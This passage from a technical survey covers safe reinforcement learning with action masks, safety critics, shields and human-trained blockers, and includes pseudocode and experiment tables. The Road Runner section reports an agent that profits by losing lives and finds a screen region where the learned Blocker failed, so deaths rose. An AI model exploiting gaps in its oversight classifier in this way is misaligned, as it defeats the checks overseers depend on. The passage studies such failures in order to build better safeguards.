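The recursion contains a next action a', and the designer has to decide who chooses it. In the example this makes no difference to ice, because B offers no way out. It makes a great deal of difference to the bridge:

| Assumed behaviour at P | risk(A, bridge) | risk(A, ice) | Blocked at A with threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always jump | 0.9 | 0.9 | bridge and ice |
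| choose at random | 0.45 | 0.9 | ice |
| always cross | 0 | 0.9 | ice |

A reward-seeking agent without a mask jumps at P. A critic trained on that agent's behaviour scores the bridge as highly as the ice and blocks both. Blocking the bridge is a false block, since the agent could have crossed it. This does no harm here because the detour is better anyway, but it would keep the agent from reaching the goal if the only route ran over the bridge.

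Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same problem in their training data. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so reckless actions tend to follow even a cautious one, and the critic learns that the cautious action was dangerous. Their method, SQRL, trains the critic on the behaviour of an agent whose actions the critic already masks. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on a combination of two policies, one that pursues the task and one that takes over when the risk is too high.

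Zhang and colleagues go further and train the critic on the safest behaviour available. They criticise Recovery RL for judging states by the task policy, which is bad at avoiding danger before it has learned anything. This criticism is a little unfair, since Thananjeyan and colleagues say they use the combined policy, but that policy also changes with the task policy. Training on the safest behaviour is easy in a DQN because it has a short list of actions. The target uses the lowest risk among the actions at s' instead of the risk of the action the agent took.

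This assumption is reasonable as long as the mask stays on. The agent at P may try to jump, but the mask will stop it. Zhang and colleagues show with a short argument that the assumption also produces the fewest false blocks of any choice. No behaviour has a lower risk than the safest one, so at a given threshold, the critic for the safest behaviour allows every action that a critic for some other behaviour would allow.

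They tested the difference on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. They took agents already trained with SAC, without safety measures, and added either a Recovery RL critic or their own. The agents had continuous actions, so each critic came with a policy that replaced blocked actions instead of masking them. On the task PointGoal1, the Recovery RL critic intervened on 55% of steps, and 11.6% of 500 test episodes still ended in a violation. Their own critic intervened on 28% of steps, with no violations and about twice the return. On the simpler DynamicEnv, using their critic instead of the Recovery RL critic reduced interventions from 67% to 24% of steps and raised the return from 1.9 to 18.8, but violations rose from 0.4% to 3.2% of episodes.

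Taking the minimum also biases the target downwards, because it favours whichever action's risk the network underestimates most. Suppose many agents in the data went left at B but none went right, and the network estimates a risk of 0.2 for right. The target for ice becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the mask allows it because the error makes a dead end look escapable. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates reward for the same reason, since it takes the maximum of its estimates.

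### Whether the agent can stay safe for ever

A discounted score needs a threshold because it turns a yes-or-no question into a graded one. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the question as it is. They consider environments without randomness and give every state-action pair a label b(s,a), which is 0 if the agent can avoid unsafe states for ever after taking a, and 1 if it can't. The correct labels satisfy

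b(s,a) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise min b(s',a'),

where the minimum runs over the actions at s'. The binary Bellman operator takes any complete set of labels and applies the right-hand side to every pair at once. A set of labels that comes out unchanged is called a fixed point.

For ordinary Q-learning with γ below 1, the corresponding operator is a contraction. Each application multiplies the largest gap between two guesses at the Q-values by at most γ, so all starting guesses converge to the same answer. The binary operator has no γ, so two guesses that differ by 1 may still differ by 1 after any number of updates, and several different sets of labels can be fixed points.

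In the bridge example, suppose the detour ends in a safe place D, the crossing ends in another safe place E, and the agent then stays where it is forever. The equation for staying at D is b(D, stay) = b(D, stay), which holds whether the label is 0 or 1, and the same is true for E. Jump, ice, left and right get the label 1 in every fixed point because they lead to the fall, but the other labels depend on the labels for staying at D and E.

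| Label at D | Label at E | Travel actions the mask allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | detour, bridge, cross |
| 0 | 1 | detour |
| 1 | 0 | bridge, cross |
| 1 | 1 | none |

All four rows are fixed points, and only the first is correct. The second and third are too cautious, but an agent that starts at A and obeys either of them never falls. The last row blocks everything.

Castellano and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every fixed point, except the one that labels everything 1 (which they call spurious), defines a set of states where the agent can stay safe for ever by choosing only actions labelled 0. The agent also cannot enter this set from outside. An exact fixed point can therefore contain false blocks but no false allows, and false blocks are the preferable error for a safety mask.

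A discount would remove the ambiguity. If the update at D multiplied the label by 0.9 each time, a wrong label of 1 would shrink to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on toward 0. But discounting also shrinks the scores of distant, unavoidable falls, which is why they fall below the threshold. Castellano and colleagues object that an approximately safe set of states may not be safe at all. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a discount, but it replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded safety margin and assumes that a disturbance responds to each agent action in the worst possible way. Its discounted operator has a single fixed point, and the safe set is the set of states whose value is at least zero as γ approaches 1.

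To train with the undiscounted version, Castellano and colleagues need some state-action pairs that they already know to be safe. Without them the network tended to collapse into labelling everything 1. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the known safe pairs.
2. Run some episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels 0, and store the transitions.
3. Compute a label for each stored transition from the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's current output. Add those at or above 0.5 to a set of unsafe examples.
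4. Train on the safe and unsafe examples with cross-entropy until the network gets every label right.
5. Recompute the labels, since the network has changed. If any of them now disagree with its predictions, go back to step 4. Otherwise collect more episodes.

The binary method was tested on a simulated pendulum with five possible torques, where falling past the horizontal counted as a failure. The baseline was a discounted critic that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, with γ = 0.9999. Over five runs, the binary method had clearly fewer failures during training. After training, an agent choosing at random among the actions this method allowed stayed safe in nearly every episode. The discounted critic reached full safety only at its strictest thresholds, where it also left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

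The pendulum is a small test, since its state has only two dimensions and safe examples are easy to find near the upright position. The theorem covers labels that satisfy the equation in every state, but training checks only the transitions collected. The approach also doesn't carry over easily to random environments, where a label of 1 would mean that harm has some positive probability, however small. On a slippery floor, every state could get that label.

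### Dead-end values as a cap on exploration

Fatemi and colleagues (2019) studied exploration in environments with many dead ends and distant rewards, where an agent exploring at random wastes most of its time in episodes it has already lost. They trained a second value function that ignores the task. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) set out the method in a patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*. The second value function uses a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state, 0 for everything else, and no discount.

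D(s,a) denotes its optimal values, and −D(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a. This is the safety critic's risk with γ = 1 and the safest behaviour assumed, and a probabilistic shield computes the same quantity from a model. In the example, D(A, ice) = −1 and D(A, bridge) = 0. An unavoidable fall has a value of −1 however many steps away it is. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that there is a gap between the values of dead ends and those of actions that are not certain to lead into one, and that the gap doesn't depend on how long the dead ends last. A single threshold can therefore, in principle, identify every action that is certain to end badly.

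The 2019 method, however, uses these values to cap the probability of each action, which is softer than a mask. The agent may choose action a with probability at most 1 + D(s,a). If the ice always leads to B, the cap is 0, as under a mask. If it leads to B 80% of the time and to safety otherwise, the cap is 0.2. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it chooses an action with probability at most λ whenever that action leads to a dead end with probability 1 − λ or more. They prove that any exploration policy that respects the cap is secure.

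One such policy is the secure random walk, which chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 + D(s,a). With the 80% ice, the weights at A are 1, 1 and 0.2, so the agent steps onto the ice about 9% of the time instead of 33%. This makes exploration much more efficient, but a secure policy can still enter dead ends. An action with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end has a cap of 0.5, so an agent that obeys the cap can enter a dead end through that action on a quarter of its visits to the state. If the caps in a state add up to less than 1, no policy can satisfy all of them. In a dead end the caps are all 0, and the secure random walk chooses uniformly.

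All the values start at zero, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri describe as a "presumption of innocence". The agent may try any action until experience indicates that it is unsafe, so the cap prevents repeated mistakes more than first ones. The binary operator shows another reason to start at zero. Without a discount, many values are consistent for a state where the agent can wait forever, and a table that starts at zero reaches the right one. A neural network can't start at exactly zero everywhere, and it generalises between states, so the table's convergence proof doesn't cover it.

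In a 2021 intensive care study, Fatemi and colleagues estimated these values with a DQN trained entirely on old patient records. They used a second network, which estimates the best available chance of recovery, to confirm suspected dead ends. By their estimates, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The values also indicated severe deterioration four to eight hours before clinicians' recorded interventions. Nobody can check from old records whether a different treatment would have saved a particular patient, so these figures depend on the networks being right. Fatemi and colleagues warn that deep Q-networks often overestimate values, which here means fewer false blocks but more false allows.

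### How far ahead a mask has to look

Two experiments compared masks with different lookahead distances. Both used PPO agents and computed their masks from a model instead of learning them, so they provide evidence about what a mask should predict, but not about how well a network can predict it.

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, trained a simulated drone to inspect every target area on a map and land, recharging along the way. They compared an unmasked agent with agents under three masks, each stricter than the last:

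- The valid mask removes only meaningless actions, such as taking off while already in the air.
- The immediate mask also removes moves into a no-fly zone on the next step.
- The invariant mask also removes any move after which the battery can't get the drone back to a landing zone.

They trained three agents of each kind on three maps. A violation ended the episode with a penalty. The agents under the invariant mask never committed a violation and learned the task early. Those under the immediate mask were still crashing in 5 to 10% of episodes after 120 million steps. Those under only the valid mask crashed in 10 to 20% of episodes throughout training and never completed the task. Of the three unmasked agents, two learned never to take off, and the third flew out and did not come back.

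The immediate mask behaves like a perfect next-state classifier, and the drone's battery problem is the ice problem on a larger scale. The mask doesn't check the battery at all, so the comparison involves more than foresight, but a one-step battery check would seldom help because a drone with one step of charge left can rarely still land. A full battery lasts 100 steps, so a drone that flies straight out passes the point of no return with roughly 50 steps left. A discounted critic would give that fatal move a risk of about 0.005 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.6 with γ = 0.99.

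Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, found almost no benefit from looking further. Their simulated satellite had to photograph targets on Earth without letting its charge drop below 20% or its reaction wheels, which turn it, exceed 80% of their top speed. They divided the relevant conditions into 100 states and estimated the transition probabilities from 10,000 simulations of every action in every state. From this model they built three shields, each with a threshold of 5%:

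- The one-step shield blocks an action if the chance that the next state is unsafe reaches the threshold.
- The two-step shield also counts a state as unsafe if it has no allowed action, and repeats the calculation until no more states join the set. Despite its name, it can therefore detect trouble many steps away.
- The "Q-optimal" shield blocks an action if the lowest achievable probability of a later violation reaches the threshold.

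They then added each shield to an agent that had trained without one but with safety in its reward, and ran 1,000 simulated missions.

| Shield | Missions with a violation | Missions that completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 11.7% | 90.9% |
| one-step | 0.6% | 85.9% |
| two-step | 0.9% | 86.2% |
| Q-optimal | 0.4% | 85.2% |

The shields differ by no more than five violations in a thousand missions, which could easily be chance. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates risk. Each of its 100 states lumps together many real conditions, including unfavourable ones, so the one-step shield already blocks actions well before the limit and leaves few violations for the other shields to prevent. The satellite's problem may also be easier than the drone's, since a satellite can often start charging or slow its wheels where it is, while the drone has to fly home first.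 The result therefore shows that one step can be enough when the steps are long (three minutes each here) and the model overestimates risk. It doesn't show that the next-state classifier would work in an environment with long dead ends.

Training with the shields in place didn't separate them either. Those agents completed the task in only 73 to 75% of missions, and the shields rejected more than half of the actions they proposed. Reed and colleagues did not penalise rejected actions, so training did little to discourage them.

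### Rare unsafe examples and the threshold

Whichever quantity the designer picks, the data usually contain very few violations. If 1 transition in 1,000 leads to an unsafe state, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is 99.9% accurate but useless. A common remedy is to show the network unsafe examples more often, but this inflates the predicted risk. If the designer resamples the data until half the examples are unsafe, an action with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of about 91%, and a 5% threshold on the output no longer corresponds to a true risk of 5%.

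A safety critic depends even more on the few violations in its data, because they are the only transitions whose target is 1. Every other high risk it predicts comes from them through the recursion. If the data contain no falls of a certain kind, the critic can't learn to recognise the states that lead to one. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with a million transitions from the replay buffer of a SAC agent. The failures tended to resemble one another, so they added another million transitions from an agent acting at random.

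They also kept only the 100 transitions before each violation and discarded the rest as less relevant. In a random environment, this kind of selection can make the critic overestimate an action's risk. For example, if an action leads to a fall one time in ten and the designer keeps only the episodes that ended in a fall, the data leave out most of the times the action did no harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues try to collect more informative data. While training the critic, their agent prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If such an action turns out to be dangerous, it exposes a false allow that the critic would otherwise have kept. The method needs a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator.

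Lowering the threshold replaces false allows with false blocks. Srinivasan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small navigation task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava and random disturbances to the agent's movements. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round. With a threshold of 0.2, it consistently crossed the bridge over repeated trials. The right choice depends on how bad a fall would be. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off on PointGoal1, where lower thresholds reduced both the violation rate and the reward.

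The threshold and the critic's γ have to be chosen together, because a threshold of 0.5 covers seven steps with one γ and 693 with another. The network's error rate on held-out data is not enough to guide this choice, because stored transitions may contain hardly any of the unsafe, high-reward actions that the mask wrongly allows and a trained agent seeks out. Training an agent under each candidate mask and counting its violations is a more reliable test, but it is dangerous outside a simulator. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tune both settings before the agent starts its real task.

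## Training the mask before the agent

In two-stage training, the designer finishes the mask before the agent starts learning its task. This is meant to confine violations to the first stage, where a simulator or a human supervisor can keep them from doing damage.

```
Stage 1: train the mask
    collect transitions and label the unsafe ones
    hold back part of the data
    fit a risk network to the rest
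    choose a threshold, using the held-back data or trial runs
    freeze the network and the threshold
    set m(s,a) = 1 if risk(s,a) ≤ threshold, otherwise 0

Stage 2: train the agent
    start with a new Q-network and an empty replay buffer
    run masked Q-learning, with the same m in the choice of
    actions and in the target
```

Freezing the mask makes the second stage simpler. The sets of allowed actions in the replay buffer never go out of date, and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with some actions missing. The designer can also test the finished mask before anything depends on it, and reuse it with other agents. But any false allow or false block left from the first stage lasts throughout the second.

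Published methods differ mainly in where the first-stage data come from.

### Exploration that is allowed to fail

In a simulator, a program can simply explore and record what goes wrong. Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, built a method called ViGIS around this idea. The designer lists several constraints and gives each one a tolerance p. A taxi company might accept a 50% chance of driving into a storm but only a 10% chance of entering a high-crime area. ViGIS then scores each action by

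V(s,a) = average over the constraints of max(0, P(s,a) − p),

where P(s,a) is the probability that the next state breaks the constraint. The mask blocks actions whose score exceeds a threshold β.

ViGIS-P, one of the two versions, calculates every score in advance from known transition probabilities, so it isn't a learned mask. Each score covers only one step ahead. The calculation includes every pair of states, so a maze of 20 by 20 squares with four actions and two constraints takes 400 × 400 × 4 × 2 = 1.28 million operations.

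ViGIS-L learns the scores from exploration, with the update

V(s,a) ← (1 − α) V(s,a) + α [ W(s') + η min V(s',a') ].

Here α is the learning rate, η is a discount factor, and W(s') is an average over the constraints, where each constraint that s' breaks contributes max(0, 1 − p) and each of the others contributes 0. This is close to a safety critic that assumes the safest future behaviour, except that it keeps adding violations after the first, so scores can exceed 1. The exploring agent ignores the task's reward. Each trial starts in a random state and stops after a fixed number of actions, which spreads the data fairly evenly over the states.

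The two versions treat tolerances differently. Suppose storms are the only constraint, the tolerance is 0.5, and an action leads into a storm 30% of the time. ViGIS-P gives the action a score of 0, because 0.3 is below 0.5. ViGIS-L records 0.5 each time the storm comes and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.15. With β = 0, ViGIS-L therefore blocks an action that the designer had declared acceptable. This difference could not appear in the task with several constraints, because every tolerance there was 0.

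In that task, a taxi crossed a 10-by-10 grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. One move in five slipped sideways. Westley and Rens ran each agent 30 times, with Q-values in a table and β = 0 for both masks. Their comparison agent used "pessimistic" Q-learning, whose target mixes the best next action's value with the worst one's.

| Agent | Violations per trial |
| --- | --- |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 1.51 |
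| ViGIS-P | 0.71 |
| ViGIS-L | 0.20 |

An ordinary Q-learning agent earned far more reward than any of these. ViGIS-P committed all its violations in two squares where the cliff and crime zones meet and even the safest move has a 10% chance of breaking a constraint. Entering those squares does not itself break a constraint, so a one-step mask allows it. ViGIS-L also takes later steps into account, which probably explains why it committed fewer violations.

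Since the mask blocks every action in those two squares, the results also depended on the fallback action. Taking the action with the lowest score caused fewer violations than taking the one with the highest expected reward. Taking no action avoided violations altogether, but the taxi then stays stopped until someone moves it. In a second task, a robber had to reach a bank vault and leave without meeting a guard who moved at random. Both versions of ViGIS finished with no violations and a high reward.

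Only ViGIS-L was tested with deep Q-networks. Westley and Rens used one Double DQN to learn the mask and another to balance a pole on a cart, with the extra constraint that the cart stay within 0.5 units of the centre. An unmasked Double DQN, penalised for each step outside the limits, averaged 7.92 violations per trial over 1,000 trials. The masked agent averaged 5.65, or 29% fewer, but after about 350 trials it earned slightly less reward than the unmasked agent. Westley and Rens give no violation count for the first phase, which they expect to run in simulation.

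A 29% reduction is small for a mask meant to allow no violations. The threshold of β = 0 may be one reason. A network seldom outputs exactly 0, so a tiny positive error blocks a safe action. If both actions get such errors, the mask blocks both and the fallback chooses the action. The method also leaves the learning target unmasked, which may explain the slightly lower reward. Westley and Rens tested neither explanation.

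Random exploration may take a long time to produce useful failures, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused them deliberately. In their navigation tasks, a simple controller started in various places and steered towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to remove one block without toppling the others, they guided the arm to the block and added random noise once it was close. They normally gave the critic 20,000 transitions collected this way, but 1,000 were enough for good performance on the block task, and performance fell significantly with fewer.

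*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the first stage further, training an exploratory policy whose value function serves as the safety critic and then a policy for getting out of danger. It trains the task policy last. Soft intervention gradually made the task policy safer, but keeping it safe throughout task training still required a hard override.

### A practice task

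An agent that explores without a goal may spend most of its time in places that don't matter for its eventual job. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train SQRL's safety critic on an easier version of the job. Pre-training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts on the practice task and updates its policy with SAC.
2. At intervals, it runs some episodes under the current mask and stores them in a separate, smaller buffer.
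3. The safety critic trains on that buffer, so its data resemble the behaviour of a masked agent.

In fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pretrained policy and learns the harder task while the critic stays fixed. Because actions are continuous, the program samples several from the policy, discards those whose risk exceeds the threshold, and draws one of the rest. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest risk. This fallback usually steadied the robot but limited the reward the agent could collect in the rest of the episode. An extra term in the policy's objective makes the policy less likely to produce risky actions.

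In theory, the critic's target should use the masked agent's next action, but Srinivasan and colleagues' program samples that action from the unmasked policy. Early in training, the critic rated most actions as dangerous, and using its own mask in the target led it to reject too many safe ones.

SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to navigate between lava pits, and it fell in 1% of the time during fine-tuning. In the second, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a SAC agent with the same practice but no safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it 50% farther. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but plain SAC performed the task better. The safety critic can be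 too cautious on this task.

Pre-training had failures too, though SQRL had fewer than the comparison methods. It lasted between 50,000 and a million steps, depending on the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a theorem about fine-tuning. Let ε be the mask's threshold. Every policy the agent passes through while learning the new task has a discounted probability of failure below ε, provided that:

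- the critic's estimate is exact for every state-action pair the agent has experienced;
- whenever an action can lead directly to an unsafe state, the chance that it does so is greater than ε;
- the pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning;
- every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state.

The proof works by contradiction. If a masked policy's risk reached ε, the policy would have to take an action that can lead directly to failure. The second condition puts that action's risk above ε, so the mask has already removed it. Strictly, the action's chance of leading directly to failure has to exceed ε/γ, because this critic discounts even an immediate failure by one step. With the defaults of ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the threshold is 14% instead of 10%. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned its policy, so it also applies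 to a DQN.

The theorem depends mostly on the second condition, which rules out the small risks that a threshold above zero is meant to handle. In a world with random disturbances, some actions will have a 5% chance of immediate failure, and the theorem does not cover them. Even when the fourth condition holds, the agent could still run out of allowed actions, because an action with a 50% chance of survival satisfies the condition but would be blocked by the mask.

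With the default settings, the mask also misses any fall that is already certain but more than six steps away, and episodes on the walking task lasted up to 500 steps. Srinivasan and colleagues make the four assumptions only for their analysis, and the falls in their experiments show that a real network doesn't satisfy them.

Most of the first stage carries over to a DQN, and masking becomes easier because the critic can score every action. The program doesn't have to sample a few actions and risk finding none that are safe. The DQN also needs the masked target, instead of SQRL's extra policy term, to discourage plans that rely on blocked actions. Starting from the practised agent is less straightforward because a Q-network stores the returns of the practice task. If the new task has different rewards, those values are wrong until the agent relearns them. The measured failure rates don't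 carry over, since they come from SAC agents with continuous actions.

### A human who blocks actions

A human supervisor can label an action as dangerous before anything bad happens, so the first stage need not include any violations. Saunders and colleagues slowed down Atari games until a person could watch every frame and block catastrophic actions. They trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these decisions, then ran the game at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker screening the agent's actions. In both phases, the agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

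They chose the threshold by starting with a very low value, which blocked many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent could learn the game. One of their methods for replacing actions never blocked the action that the classifier rated least dangerous, so the agent always had a fallback.

| Game | Catastrophe | Agent | Result under the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | paddle too near the bottom of the screen | A3C | none |
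| Space Invaders | shooting the player's own barriers | Double DQN | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | A3C | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders also played well. Saunders and colleagues then applied the Pong Blocker to other agents, including a Double DQN and an A3C agent that had previously earned rewards for causing the catastrophe. The Blocker stopped every attempt to cause it without preventing any of the agents from mastering the game.

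A player can avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle back up, so neither the human nor the classifier needed to recognise dead ends. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

In Road Runner, the agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found a place on the screen, unlike those in the training images, where the Blocker failed to prevent its death, and the death rate climbed to 0.002 per frame. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which brought the rate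 down to 0.0001. Label quality evidently mattered a great deal, but the corrected Blocker still let some deaths through.

The labelling cost depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

An agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes is a poor source of training data for a mask, because it produces few examples of them. In Pong, each observation took the human 0.8 seconds, about one in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 of them, which comes to about four and a half hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). But the agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone. After that, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and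 colleagues estimate that collecting the data would take at least a year of human time, since an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the places where it could fall.

Many later systems that learn from human interventions still rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives those jobs to a second agent and keeps the human as a backup. The second agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, so the method has no frozen first stage.

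### Safe data only

Some designers have no failures to learn from and cannot risk causing any. An ordinary safety critic trained on data without failures would predict zero risk everywhere. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* instead relies on how familiar an action is. It starts from a behaviour policy, which gives each action in a state a probability and is supposed to stay within the safe states. This policy can come from hand-written rules, a network that imitates an existing controller, or records of safe operation. It doesn't have to perform the task well, but it has to be random enough to try different safe actions.

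The behaviour policy acts as a soft mask. Let b(a|s) be the probability it gives to action a. To keep every probability above zero, the method mixes in a small share of random choice, so that b̃(a|s) = (1 − η) b(a|s) + η/n, where n is the number of actions and η is a small constant. The Q-learning target is then

y = r + γ λ ln Σ b̃(a'|s') exp( Q(s',a') / λ ),

where the sum runs over all actions a'. This target is the result of letting the agent choose its next action probabilities freely but charging it λ times their divergence from b̃. (The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) A large λ keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy. As λ approaches 0, the expression approaches an ordinary maximum over all the actions that b̃ allows. If η is also 0, so that some actions have no probability at all, the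 limit is exactly the masked target.

The bridge example shows how soft the mask can be. Suppose the behaviour policy always crosses at P and η = 0.02, so b̃ gives the jump a probability of 1%. Suppose also that the network was never trained on a jump and wrongly extrapolates its value as 20, while crossing is worth 10.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value the target uses at P | 15.4 | 10.2 |
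| Resulting value of the bridge | 13.9 | 9.2 |
| Chance of jumping at P after training | 99.6% | 2.7% |

With λ = 1, the bridge looks better than the detour, which is worth 12, and the trained agent nearly always jumps. The method prevents this only if λ is large compared with the network's errors. With λ = 10, the agent still jumps on 2.7% of its visits to P, whereas a correct hard mask would never let it jump.

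*Safe-Support Q-Learning* describes a two-stage method that first trains the Q-function and then derives a policy from it. Both of those stages fall within the second stage of the procedure above, and building the behaviour policy belongs to the first. With a short list of actions, the final policy can be computed directly by making each action's probability proportional to b̃(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so there is no second network to train.

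*Safe-Support Q-Learning* reports results on two small tasks, averaged over five runs each. On FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes, the behaviour policy never stepped into a hole. The method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy, and both ended up outperforming that policy. Because training never included a step into a hole, the values of moves into holes stayed at zero in both tables. Zero is low enough to discourage those moves when the only reward is positive.

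The second task was Cart-Pole, where the pole counted as unsafe beyond 9 degrees from vertical. With two discrete actions, the DQN version reached the best possible score, whether the behaviour policy was hand-built or learned from records. Most of the comparison methods, including a plain DQN, failed or were unstable. The trained agents also had fewer unsafe episodes than the others at most levels of reward, though not always zero. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from records, the method became too cautious and performed poorly, apparently because it had imitated the controller imperfectly.

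Whether violations occurred during training depends on the behaviour policy. The theory assumes that this policy stays in safe states, but a policy that imitates safe records may not. When the method learns from records, it uses the imitating policy only to compute the target, never to choose actions. The method can't tell a dangerous action from an untried one using safe records alone, so it discourages both.

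### States the data did not cover

A frozen mask is applied to every state the agent reaches in the second stage, including any that were missing from the mask's training data. Suppose the first-stage data in the bridge example include falls from B but no jump from P. The network correctly blocks ice, but its output for the jump is extrapolated from other states and actions. If that output is below the threshold, the mask allows the jump. With an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent that has discovered the jump's reward then falls in about 90% of episodes, and none of those falls changes the mask.

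Held-back test data have the same gap. The size of the problem depends on how different the two stages are. Suppose the mask is wrong on a fraction e of the first-stage data, and the second-stage agent visits no state-action pair more than c times as often as it appeared in the first stage. The mask's error rate in the second stage is then at most c × e. If the agent spends half its time on pairs that made up one in a thousand of the training examples, c is at least 500, so even with a first-stage error rate of 0.1%, the upper bound on the second-stage rate is at least 50%. If the agent visits a pair that never appeared in the first stage, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

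This happened in Road Runner, where the agent's search for points took it to a place that the Blocker's training images hadn't covered. The coverage condition in the SQRL theorem excludes such places by assumption, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave unfamiliar states to future work. Lowering the threshold helps only if the network's uncertainty raises its risk estimate, so it does nothing when the network confidently predicts a risk near zero.

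*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a more recent system can make this mistake. Its filters learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then compute safety from those predictions. In one demonstration, a simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training data. When the world model simulated the car driving in, its next prediction put the car in a familiar, safe place elsewhere, so a filter built on those predictions does not detect the danger.

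To address this, they treat unfamiliar transitions as unsafe. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions disagree, after allowing for randomness in the environment. If the disagreement exceeds a limit, the predicted state counts as a failure, and the safety calculation also avoids actions that would lead there later. They set the limit using held-back trajectories so that only a small share of familiar ones exceeds it. This limits false blocks in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter catches every dangerous unfamiliar state.

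For a car with three steering actions, Seo and colleagues trained the safety values with a Double DQN on 1,000 trajectories, none of which entered the unsafe region. The filter still flagged 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. When they loosened the limit, it flagged only 43% of the unsafe states.

In another, harder task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The filters used SAC instead of a DQN and monitored an already trained policy over 1,000 attempts.

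| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| successful examples only, unfamiliar states blocked | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| known failures, and unfamiliar states blocked | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Blocking unfamiliar states reduced failures by a third compared with the filter based only on recorded failures. It also overrode five times as many actions, and one attempt in five still failed. Using familiarity alone, learned from successful examples, helped much less. Seo and colleagues caution that a world model can also be wrong in familiar states, where its networks may all make the same mistake. A filter like this also keeps an agent that is still learning away from anything new, including better ways of doing the task, and these tests don't measure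 that drawback.

Coverage errors aren't always serious. When Thananjeyan and colleagues froze their safety critic and recovery policy after pre-training, performance on the block task fell only a little. Leaving out the pre-training did far more harm. Their deliberate failures all took place near the block that the arm had to remove, where the task agent also spent its time. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it.

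A designer who can't predict where the agent will go can repeat the first stage. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for another round of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes, or whenever it approaches an unfamiliar region, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. The human could rest between rounds, but only if the program that brings them back never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

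## Training the mask and the agent together

In joint training, the mask and the Q-network learn during the same run. This suits designers who have no simulator or human teacher to train the mask first, or who can't predict which states the agent will reach. When the agent reaches new states, the mask gets data from them too, so it can correct errors caused by gaps in its earlier data, which a frozen mask could not. However, the agent relies on the mask before the mask has learned anything.

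### The joint procedure

```
start with an untrained risk network, an untrained Q-network
and an empty replay buffer

allowed(s):
    return all actions a with risk(s,a) ≤ threshold
    if there are none, return only fallback(s)

at each step:
    with probability ε:  a = random choice from allowed(s)
    otherwise:           a = argmax of Q(s,a) over allowed(s)
    take a, observe r and s'
    u = 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise 0
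    store (s, a, r, s', u)

    update the mask on one batch:
        if u = 1:                          z = 1
        if the episode ended safely at s': z = 0
        otherwise:  z = γ_risk · min of risk_target(s',a') over all a'
        adjust the risk network to shrink (risk(s,a) − z)²

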